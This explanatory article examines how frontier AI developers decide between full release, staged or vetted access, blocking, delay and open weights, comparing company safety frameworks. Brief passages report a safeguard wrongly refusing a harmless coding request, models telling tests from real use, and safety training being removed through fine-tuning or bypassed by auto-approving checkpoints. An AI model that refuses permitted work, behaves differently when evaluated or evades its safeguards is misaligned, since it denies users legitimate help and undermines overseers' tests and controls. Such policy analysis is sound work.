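# Narrower, Later or Less Capable: Alternatives to Full Release in Safety Reviews of Frontier AI Models

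## What a pre-release safety review decides

Frontier AI models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They can write software, answer expert questions in science and, when given tools, work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all build them. Before any of these companies lets outsiders use a new model, its staff conduct a pre-release safety review, in which they test the model for dangerous abilities, judge what harm could follow, and decide the terms of release. Most reviews concentrate on a few dangers: help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and models that act with little human control.

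The practice is young and mostly voluntary. In 2023 companies began to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. That year several developers added safeguards to new models before launch because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence of the danger, and reviewers usually face this kind of uncertainty.

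### Who takes part

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each participant and their powers. Other companies divide the work differently. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is replacing the framework, so the arrangements described here are those of April 2025.

Safety staff start the process by writing threat models, which describe how a particular kind of person could use the model to cause a particular harm. OpenAI has a head of preparedness for this work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the job advertisement listed the duties as running capability tests, setting risk thresholds, and determining when a model needs more safeguards or deployment restrictions. Testers try to get the model to show its dangerous abilities, some through automated tests and others through red-teaming, in which people play the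 attacker and look for weaknesses. Evaluators from outside the company can also test the model, but OpenAI commits to using them only where it judges that a launch warrants deeper testing and where suitable testers are available.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. It recommends what to do but has no veto. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it where necessary. One person is therefore responsible for the company's commercial success and also accepts the remaining danger on behalf of everyone else. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating that acceptance before release.

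Organisation charts are a poor guide to how much influence each participant has, and they change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) states that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### From capability test to system card

A review usually starts by testing the most dangerous things the model can do. Under the 2025 framework, testers use a version that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what a determined attacker could extract. They run it at its strongest settings and with the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). Every model within the framework's scope goes through automated tests. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of expert red-teaming.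 OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after launch. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability entirely.

The review then compares the model with the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two levels. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is "Critical" if it makes an unprecedented kind of threat possible. Certain scores on the automated tests, fixed in advance, indicate that a model has crossed a threshold, but the committee considers all the evidence before deciding whether it has. The company can release a "High" model only after putting adequate safeguards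 in place. For a "Critical" model, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Safeguards are measures that reduce harm from a model. OpenAI sorts its safeguards against malicious users by the claim each would support. The company may argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model because it has learned to refuse, that monitoring will catch misuse before the harm grows too large, or that the people who get access are trustworthy. For each safeguard, staff choose how to measure its effectiveness and what level it must reach.

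Inherent risk is the danger before any safeguards, and residual risk is the danger that remains after them. Someone has to accept the residual risk or do more to reduce it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls that person the "risk owner", an established term in safety engineering. In the paper's worked example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, finds that some harmful answers still get through, and adds a second training method to catch more of them. But safeguards can also create new risks. Training on human feedback can make a model flatter its users, and the risk owner may have to accept that as well.

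OpenAI's committee can then find the safeguards sufficient and recommend the launch, ask for more evidence about them, or find them insufficient and recommend changes. Leadership makes the decision, and the company publishes a system card, which reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some developers also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries, and AI companies are still some way from matching them. In guidelines on training quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star".

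A company can repeat this sequence for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment (use inside the company) and external deployment as separate stages with separate protections. The 2025 framework also requires the company to reassess the model when a significant change in the terms of release, such as letting customers retrain it, means the earlier reports no longer apply.

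### A gate and a choice

A company reviewing a model before release can launch it in full, which means offering it to any paying or registered user with its main abilities intact, or hold it back. It can also limit who gets access, block some abilities, delay the launch, release a weaker model instead, or keep the model in-house. Whether the company considers these other options depends on how it frames the decision.

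Reviewers may be asked to pass or fail a single launch that staff propose, which goes ahead if its risk is below a set limit. Alternatively, they may compare several possible releases and choose the one with the best balance of benefit and harm.

Suppose a company has built a model that is good at finding flaws in software, and its policy forbids any release with more than $10 million a month in expected harm. (Real frameworks typically set no such numerical limit.) Staff estimate that a full release would bring users $100 million of benefit a month and cause $9 million of expected harm, so the policy allows it. A second plan would give everyone the same model but limit its attack-writing abilities to security firms the company has vetted. Staff estimate that this plan would bring $96 million of benefit a month and cause $2 million of expected harm.

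The narrower launch has the higher net benefit, at $94 million against $91 million. The wider launch adds $4 million of benefit but $7 million of harm. But both plans meet the limit, so a reviewer who checks only the proposed launch against it will correctly approve that launch under the company's rules.

The comparison does not always favour caution. If vetting shut out so many small firms that the narrower plan brought only $80 million of benefit, the full release would have the higher net benefit, $91 million against $78 million. Gates also have merits. A company can set the limit before it has a finished product to sell, and outsiders can check whether it kept to the limit. A company that only weighed benefits against harms could justify almost any risk by expecting large enough benefits. The two methods work best together, with the gate ruling out intolerable options and the comparison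 choosing among the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the two, listing criteria for whether a risk is acceptable separately from criteria for deciding between options such as deployment, delay and restriction.

OpenAI's 2025 framework is closer to a gate. It describes leadership's decision as "go/no-go", and the committee judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risk for the *proposed* deployment. "Alternative deployment conditions" appear only in the third of the committee's possible findings, after the proposal has failed. The procedure includes no instruction to look for a better option when the proposal succeeds. A narrower launch can enter the process earlier, because OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes vetting users and widening access in steps, and staff may build these into the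 proposal from the start. But they have to do so only until the safeguards are sufficient, so in the invented case they could stop at $9 million.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar policy from one developer, under which leaders ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the model. The paper gave the policy 75% for its "go/no-go" protocol and suggested adding more detail about who decides and when. The suggestion did not include comparing possible launches.

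Older industries have a rule that joins the two forms. Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", operators must still reduce a risk below the intolerable level if they can do so at reasonable cost, until it is low enough to need no further treatment. In the British nuclear industry, as Ziosi and colleagues recount, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. An operator whose risk falls between those figures has to consider alternatives, because a cheap and much safer one would show that the risk was not yet as low as practicable. The invented full release would probably fail this test.

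### When usefulness and danger lie in the same field

For many products the distinction would hardly matter. If a model's dangerous knowledge is of no use to most customers, the company can block it for everybody and lose little. An accountant will not miss advice on growing a pathogen. (A vaccine researcher might, so even biology is not a clean case.)

Cybersecurity is harder because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the methods behind strong defences also underlie offensive tools, and that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive technology. Full release strengthens both sides, while refusing to release the model to attackers would also keep it from defenders. Much of the value lies in the options between these, which can give defenders earlier or fuller access than attackers.

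Timing matters because attackers can adopt new tools faster than defenders. Defenders in critical sectors need to know that a tool is reliable before they depend on it, and they have no standard way to check. Attackers can use a tool even if it often fails. Releasing a model to everyone on the same day could therefore favour attackers for a while, even if defenders gained more in the end. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes keeping evaluation and defence ahead of offence as a central challenge, and its priorities include tools that help defenders patch flaws faster.

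The choice of how to release a model matters more as models become more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small change in who can use such a model may greatly change how much harm results, depending on what attackers can already get elsewhere. If they can download a comparable model and run it privately, a narrow release protects less, because the release adds less risk to what people could already do (its marginal risk).

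### What is still unsettled

Comparing release options requires an estimate of the risk of each. Capability thresholds, the usual tool, cannot provide one because they describe only the model. A model that can break into a hardened network can do so whether fifty firms or fifty million people have access to it, so its capability score is the same for every option that leaves the model unchanged. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers use capability as a proxy for risk, and that this proxy often leaves out the circumstances that determine how likely and how severe the harm would be. In American aviation, by contrast, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

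Even when a threshold is sound, developers often leave out a safety margin for weak testing or for safeguards that users learn to evade. They also tend to judge dangers one at a time, though restricting a model's cyber abilities may do nothing about its risks in biology. Ziosi and colleagues find no settled way to combine such different risks, and no agreement on whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. If each company measures marginal risk against its rivals' latest models, every launch can appear to add little danger while the total keeps rising.

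There is also no accepted method for making the choice. Other fields have several, including cost-benefit analysis, but Ziosi and colleagues describe their suitability for frontier AI as "largely untested". Cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price, and both problems arise here. A real review lacks the precise dollar figures used in the invented example. This weakens any claim to have found the best option, but reviewers can often tell that one plan exposes far fewer people to a danger than another without knowing either risk exactly.

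Outsiders know least about the option of keeping a model inside the company, though it looks like the cautious one. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and their rules for deciding this are largely not public. Safety cases might make more of the reasoning public, though Ziosi and colleagues warn that such cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. A safety case also addresses whether a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, so a company could write a convincing one for a full release without having examined anything narrower.

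## The options short of a full release

The alternatives to a full release restrict who gets the model, what it will do for them, when they get it, or how they run it. Companies often combine these restrictions. For instance, a company might give vetted firms access a month before everyone else and run the model only on its own servers.

### From smaller models to fewer users

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Fearing malicious use, OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller one. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months. The smallest, released in February, had 124 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers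 a model learns in training. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps, from smaller versions to the full model, and called this "staged release". The term now covers any release in steps, each wider or more capable than the last, with a decision between steps. Between the GPT-2 releases, OpenAI staff looked for misuse of the smaller versions, while four university partners studied the model under non-commercial agreements or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

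Many academics thought from the start that the caution was unnecessary. Within a day of the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted largely negatively, calling the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for publicity. Students in Munich and at Brown University then replicated GPT-2. The Munich student decided not to publish his copy, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. Although other developers had released larger models by November, OpenAI kept to its release schedule to give the field a complete test case.

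GPT-2's staged release is weak evidence about whether staging works. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but the model may never have been very dangerous, or OpenAI may have failed to detect misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought that state-backed groups and others with similar resources were most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI was least able to monitor those groups.

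Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, considered model size a very imprecise control. The smaller versions of GPT-2 were worse at harmless writing too, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it. He proposed "structured access", in which developers keep a model on their own computers and let people use it remotely, under rules on who may use it and for what. Developers must also prevent users from copying or modifying the model, since either would let them remove the rules. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example. The company allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

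*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the options on a line with six positions: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (people use the model on a website or in an app), API access (outside programmers connect their own software to it), downloadable weights, and fully open, which adds the training data and everything else. Towards the open end, outsiders can study a system more easily and its developer has less control over it. The line shows this trade-off well, but it mixes staged release, which is a choice about timing, with choices about where the model runs. Solaiman treats whom to admit as a further choice, which a developer can combine with hosting or downloads.

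Once companies mostly hosted their models, "staged release" took on a vaguer meaning. According to the post *Staged release*, it can now mean releasing a weaker version first, as with GPT-2, but also limiting access to a few users at first or withholding some features. The post questions the value of staging, because few launches advanced the frontier by much, and good testing and monitoring would leave few problems for staging to reveal. But it expects staging to matter more once modest gains in ability could enable catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's decision to class GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity suggests that this point has been reached for at least one danger.

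### Who gets the model

The narrowest option is not to release the model. Outsiders then cannot misuse it unless someone steals it, but they get none of its benefits, and only the company's own researchers can study it. The company must still decide whether to let its staff use the model, because they could misuse it and it could make damaging mistakes on the company's own systems. Either way, the company can release the model later.

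A company can give a government the model first, either to test or to use. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate their models before launch. OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar agreements, which they renegotiated, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Such testing may catch a danger that the company missed, but it is voluntary and the centre has no permanent legal standing. One analyst told CNN that the centre also lacks the staff and computing power of the companies it checks.

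Early use gives public defenders a head start, provided they get the model. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the main US cyberdefence agency received full access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview only in June 2026, about two months after the model alarmed governments, banks and utilities. At that point, the White House had still not set clear terms for the agency's use of it.

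Companies want early access too. A White House "trusted partner" programme gives selected firms advanced models before the public gets them, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about it in September 2026. That month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. This kind of secrecy adds to the drawbacks of a restricted list, because firms cannot prepare to meet criteria they do not know.

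The developer can also do the vetting itself. Under trusted access, it gives a model only to people or organisations it has checked, often with fewer restrictions than other customers face. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating breaches and analysing malware. Individuals can apply for this tier only.
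- **Red Team Access** adds authorised attacks on an organisation's systems and the writing of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Anthropic allows up to 75 users per organisation.
- **Specialized Access** extends this work to systems such as power grids and flight controls, for up to 25 users.

Individual applicants show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, describe their security work, and attest that they have controls such as multi-factor authentication. An in-house red team must also prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a scheme that has paid for reports of flaws for at least a year. The team also confirms that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and it shows its testers' qualifications, published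 work or a redacted report. An outside testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Smaller firms without these can offer a combination of other evidence, including two certified testers and a record of recent work.

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the latter. It reviews Specialized applications with the US government and sets no target response time for them. It requires most participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

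OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. Only organisations can apply for the Red tier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported in April 2026 that the company had started with automated identity checks in February, then added tiers for people willing to prove they were defenders. Individuals must now be adults in a supported region, have a paid plan, and sign in with a physical security key that OpenAI can verify. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants must pass a government ID check.

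An ID makes a user traceable, a work history makes it more likely that the user has a legitimate reason to ask, and a security key makes the account harder to steal. None of these checks rules out an approved employee who turns to crime. Some of the evidence is also only the applicant's word, since organisations attest to their own security controls. Solaiman warned that approved users can share screens or passwords, which is one reason for companies to cap the number of users and monitor use.

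Vetting can also exclude honest users. After OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed the affected individuals from the Blue tier and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of readmission. People in unsupported regions cannot join, whatever their credentials.

Giving access to anyone who pays is the loosest restriction of this kind and barely differs from a full release. Requiring payment makes it harder to open many anonymous accounts, but it reveals little about what customers intend and excludes people who depend on free access. Anthropic's programme and OpenAI's individual route both exclude free accounts, so they use payment as a first filter before the real checks.

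### What the model will do

A company can also restrict what a model helps with, rather than who can use it. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or add a misuse classifier, a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones. Under an earlier version of its cyber rules, Anthropic blocked work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and customers could not apply for an exemption. It also blocked work that defenders sometimes need, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but vetted users could have that block lifted. OpenAI's safeguards can also slow a request or send it to a different model.

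Blocking reduces casual misuse without affecting most customers' work. But the ability remains in the model, so a user who evades the block can still reach it. Blocking also catches harmless requests. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for interesting patterns in new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The safeguards rejected the request as a violation of company policy. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but Anthropic warns that even approved users will have some permitted work refused. As long as the company hosts the model, it can adjust the blocks whenever it finds a mistake.

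A developer can go further and keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This leaves less for someone who gets around the safeguards to find, but vetted users lose access to that knowledge too. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients. It could remove medical text from the training data, or leave the text in and deny access to anyone who wants to use the model for diagnosis. The second method keeps the model's medical knowledge available to everyone else. Restoring omitted knowledge would require more training.

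The company can also withhold tools and features such as fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own examples. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove GPT-4's trained protections. Withholding the service closes that route, but also denies it to customers who need a specialised model. Stopping users from building their own scaffolding around a model is harder, as *Staged release* concedes. A commenter on the post suggested that rate limits combined with monitoring could prevent some of it.

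Limits on autonomous running time restrict how long a model can work unsupervised. Toh and Jain rank autonomy from level 0, where a system only answers prompts, through work with human checkpoints at level 2, to level 4, where it can acquire resources or create other agents. If a company made its model stop for human approval every half hour, this would interrupt an unattended cyberattack and give someone a chance to notice a model going wrong, though an attacker could write a script that approves every step. The limit would not prevent a model from giving a dangerous recipe short enough to fit in one answer, and honest users could no longer leave a long job running overnight.

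Shipping a smaller or earlier model reduces every danger that grows with ability, including those that nobody tested for, but it gives every customer worse performance. A company can lessen this drawback by offering a choice, as OpenAI does on its Blue tier. Users on that tier can choose GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards or two other GPT-6 models with fewer refusals. Users in an organisation with Red approval can also get fewer refusals on Astra. The company can move customers to the stronger model at any time.

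### When the model arrives

A delay reduces harm only if someone uses the time. Defenders might repair flaws the model can find, or the company might improve its safeguards. Solaiman found no standard length for the gap between release stages, but noted that serious research on social effects takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

A fixed delay gives everyone a date to prepare for, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. But the date arrives even if nobody is ready. The alternative is to wait for a condition, such as most users of a vulnerable program having installed a fix. OpenAI came close to this in August 2019, when it planned to release the full GPT-2 in a few months but said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change the plan. A condition ties the release to the danger itself, but someone has to judge whether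 the company has met it, and a company that is losing sales while it waits has a reason to judge generously.

Either kind of delay hurts honest users, because they go without the model while they wait. A delay also becomes less useful as rivals catch up, as happened with GPT-2. Giving defenders the model during the wait reduces both problems, because some of the benefit arrives early and defenders can use the time to make repairs. The company can extend a delay at any time before launch, but after that it needs some other restriction to keep control.

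### Hosted access or downloadable weights

Most of the restrictions above depend on the company running the model on its own servers, where it can monitor use, limit the number of requests, close accounts and update safeguards. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the company has none of these controls over it. The company also can't recall the weights, because other people can keep and share their copies even if it deletes the original file or stops supporting the model.

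People who download a model can also undo its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite a team that removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing, and another that did something similar with only about a hundred examples. A company that reviews the original model before release therefore learns little about the versions that will circulate later. Shevlane describes attempts to make downloaded models harder to alter, including encryption and a design so sensitive to changes that retraining ruins the model, but he calls the effort "an uphill struggle".

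Publishing only part of a system does not solve the problem. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. As Shevlane points out, users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Limiting downloads to approved people is also unreliable, because one of them can pass the file on. Even a temporary restriction can fail. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked after 12 days.

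Open weights still have large benefits. People can run a model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to neglected languages, audit it independently, and depend less on a few firms. Shevlane thinks hosted services could provide some of these benefits. For example, outside researchers could submit a test for the developer to run on the private model, and the developer would return the results.

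Critics of hosting object that it lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights gives people the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. He also doubts that wider access would make power more equal. He gives the example of handcuffs, which, once widely available, benefited police officers most because the law already allowed them to make arrests. His reply is more effective against the idea that open weights are inherently democratic than as a case for leaving the decision with developers. Shevlane himself suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

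A hosted release is easier to reverse, but only in part. Closing an attacker's account prevents further use of the model, but the attacker keeps any working exploit the model has already produced.

### Tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain propose that national AI safety institutes or an international standards body, rather than developers, decide access by placing every AI system in one of three tiers. Tier 1 systems would be for learning. They would have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone could use them anonymously or download their weights. Tier 2 systems would be for research and development, with identity checks that become stricter as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 would contain frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use, for approved purposes, with full records and no public weights.

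A regulator would score each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). Each score points to a tier, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A system with Tier 2 capability that can act for long periods without supervision would therefore belong in Tier 3. The proposal also limits the breadth of access, X, which runs from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads. X may not exceed B(C, A, D, S), the widest access at which expected harm stays within the regulator's tolerance. This bound falls as capability, autonomy or consequence rises, and reaches zero at the capability level above which nobody should build or deploy a system.

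Anthropic and OpenAI each use tiers to decide which customers get fewer refusals on their own models. Each company chooses what evidence to require, and neither recognizes the other's approvals. If public bodies instead set common tiers for all developers, including those that publish weights, the developer's commercial interest would be removed from the decision. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government are already a small step in that direction, but they cover only its highest tier and its own models.

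The proposal has a serious gap, because its limit on access depends on risk estimates for each release option, which reviewers already lack. Toh and Jain admit that the scheme depends on a young science of evaluation and on cooperation between countries, and that weights will still leak. The maximum rule is also a problem, because good safeguards can widen access within a tier but cannot move a system to a lower one. Taken literally, the rule would stop a company from selling a frontier model to the public with its dangerous abilities blocked, even if the blocks worked well.

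### The options side by side

Each row describes a restriction used alone, except the last, which shows what changes when the company publishes the weights.

| Option | Danger reduced | What remains | Cost to legitimate users | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release or internal use | Outside misuse, accidents in use | Theft | All benefits | Yes, by releasing later |
| Internal use only | Outside misuse | Theft, staff misuse, accidents inside | All direct access | Yes |
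| Government first | Dangers missed in company tests, slow public defence | Misuse after wider launch | A wait for everyone else | Yes |
| Vetted organisations | Misuse by unknown users | Dishonest insiders, shared accounts | Paperwork, waiting, wrongful exclusion | Yes, for future use |
| Paying customers | Anonymous bulk misuse | Misuse by anyone who pays | Loss of free access | Yes |
| Blocked subjects | Casual misuse | Evasion | Wrongly refused work | Yes, if hosted |
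| Knowledge left out of training | Misuse of that knowledge | Other dangers, retraining if weights are public | Loss of the subject, even for vetted users | Only with more training |
| Withheld tools or limited running time | Automated attacks, unsupervised errors | Dangerous answers, users' own tools | Fewer features, interrupted work | Yes, if hosted |
| Smaller or earlier model | Dangers that grow with ability | Dangers the weaker model still has | Worse performance | Yes, by upgrading |
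| Fixed delay | Harm that preparation can prevent | Unreadiness on the launch date | A known wait | Until launch |
| Delay until a condition is met | The danger named in the condition | Other dangers, lenient judgement | An open-ended wait | Until launch |
| Hosted access | Modification, unmonitored use | Evasion, harmful output already obtained | Less privacy and independence | Yes, for future use |
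| Downloadable weights | Dependence on one company | Misuse without monitoring or safeguards | Need for suitable hardware | No |

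## What company policies and laws require

Nearly all the published rules on releasing models require a company to show that its chosen launch is acceptable, but not that it is better than the alternatives. Under these rules, narrower access, delay and withholding are remedies for a launch that is too risky, so a company whose launch passes has no duty to consider them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came closest to requiring a comparison, in a policy it published in December 2026 and removed from its website the next day. That policy mainly concerns whether to publish a model's weights.

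### Conditions for stopping

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.) Nine frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. In both cases, the developer commits to stop if a dangerous ability appears before it has suitable safeguards. The commitment ends once the safeguards are in place, even if another kind of launch would be much safer. The wording varies between companies:

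| Company | Words in its framework | Condition for halting deployment? | Condition for halting development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No deployment of "High" models "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized" | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Above set levels, models without mitigations "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | "We will stop development" if a model reaches the critical level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Yes | Yes |
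| Amazon | Above set levels, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards" | Yes | No |
| xAI | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Yes | No |

Meta's policy has the bluntest wording, but that wording applies only when mitigation fails. Meta also sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could stay below them because rivals already offer an equally dangerous one. When a model is one level down, at high risk, Meta's 2025 framework requires the company to keep it in-house with a limited research team until mitigations lower the risk. Reviewers can apply that rule without asking whether a release to vetted users would be better.

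Amazon's "appropriate safeguards" could include a restricted launch, but the quoted rule doesn't specify when the team should prefer one. xAI relies more than most developers on numerical test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement, but a model's score can't show which of two launches would do less harm.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company makes a go/no-go decision on the proposed terms of release and considers other terms only if those fail. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI set out further measures on 18 November 2026, covering training through deployment, and that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Earlier checks give reviewers more chances to stop a dangerous model, but a company can pass every check without asking whether a narrower launch would be better.

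### Anthropic's account of risks and benefits

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Besides limiting risk, Anthropic must explain in the report whether it believes the risks of its models are "justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why.

This clause makes benefits part of the decision, but it doesn't require comparing different launches. In the invented case of the model that finds software flaws, a report could truthfully conclude that the full release's benefits justified its risks, even though the narrower launch had a higher net benefit.

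Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They do not need a new Risk Report for each launch, but when Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

One clause in Anthropic's policy comes close to requiring the company to consider what would happen if it launched nothing new. If Anthropic judges that the whole industry is imposing a high level of risk, and defends its own conduct partly by pointing to the risk from rivals, it must describe the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or of advancing the frontier. If that defence played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose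 Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report. However, the clause doesn't require Anthropic to describe the benefits of waiting or of releasing less.

Outside reviewers could raise those options, because their role under the policy includes recommending further ways to reduce risk. But a full outside review is required only if the Trust requests one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment, mostly on models that Anthropic has already deployed.

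### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls the version that ended this promise the policy's most significant update yet.

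Version 3.0 split the old policy in two. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone, and a separate set of plans for itself. It still promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
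- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The policy has other thresholds, two for chemical and biological weapons and one for misaligned models in sensitive positions, but reaching them does not trigger a promised delay. It has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model could be exceptionally good at breaking into computers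 without triggering any of these promises.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy versions that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though a company would have that freedom without a policy. In the policy itself, the company also says it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

Anthropic says it made the change because one company cannot control the total risk. If one company stopped while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

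A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, replied that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. The commenter argued that if the company had meant to be bound only when others accepted equivalent policies, it could have written that, and called the change to a conditional promise "massive". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

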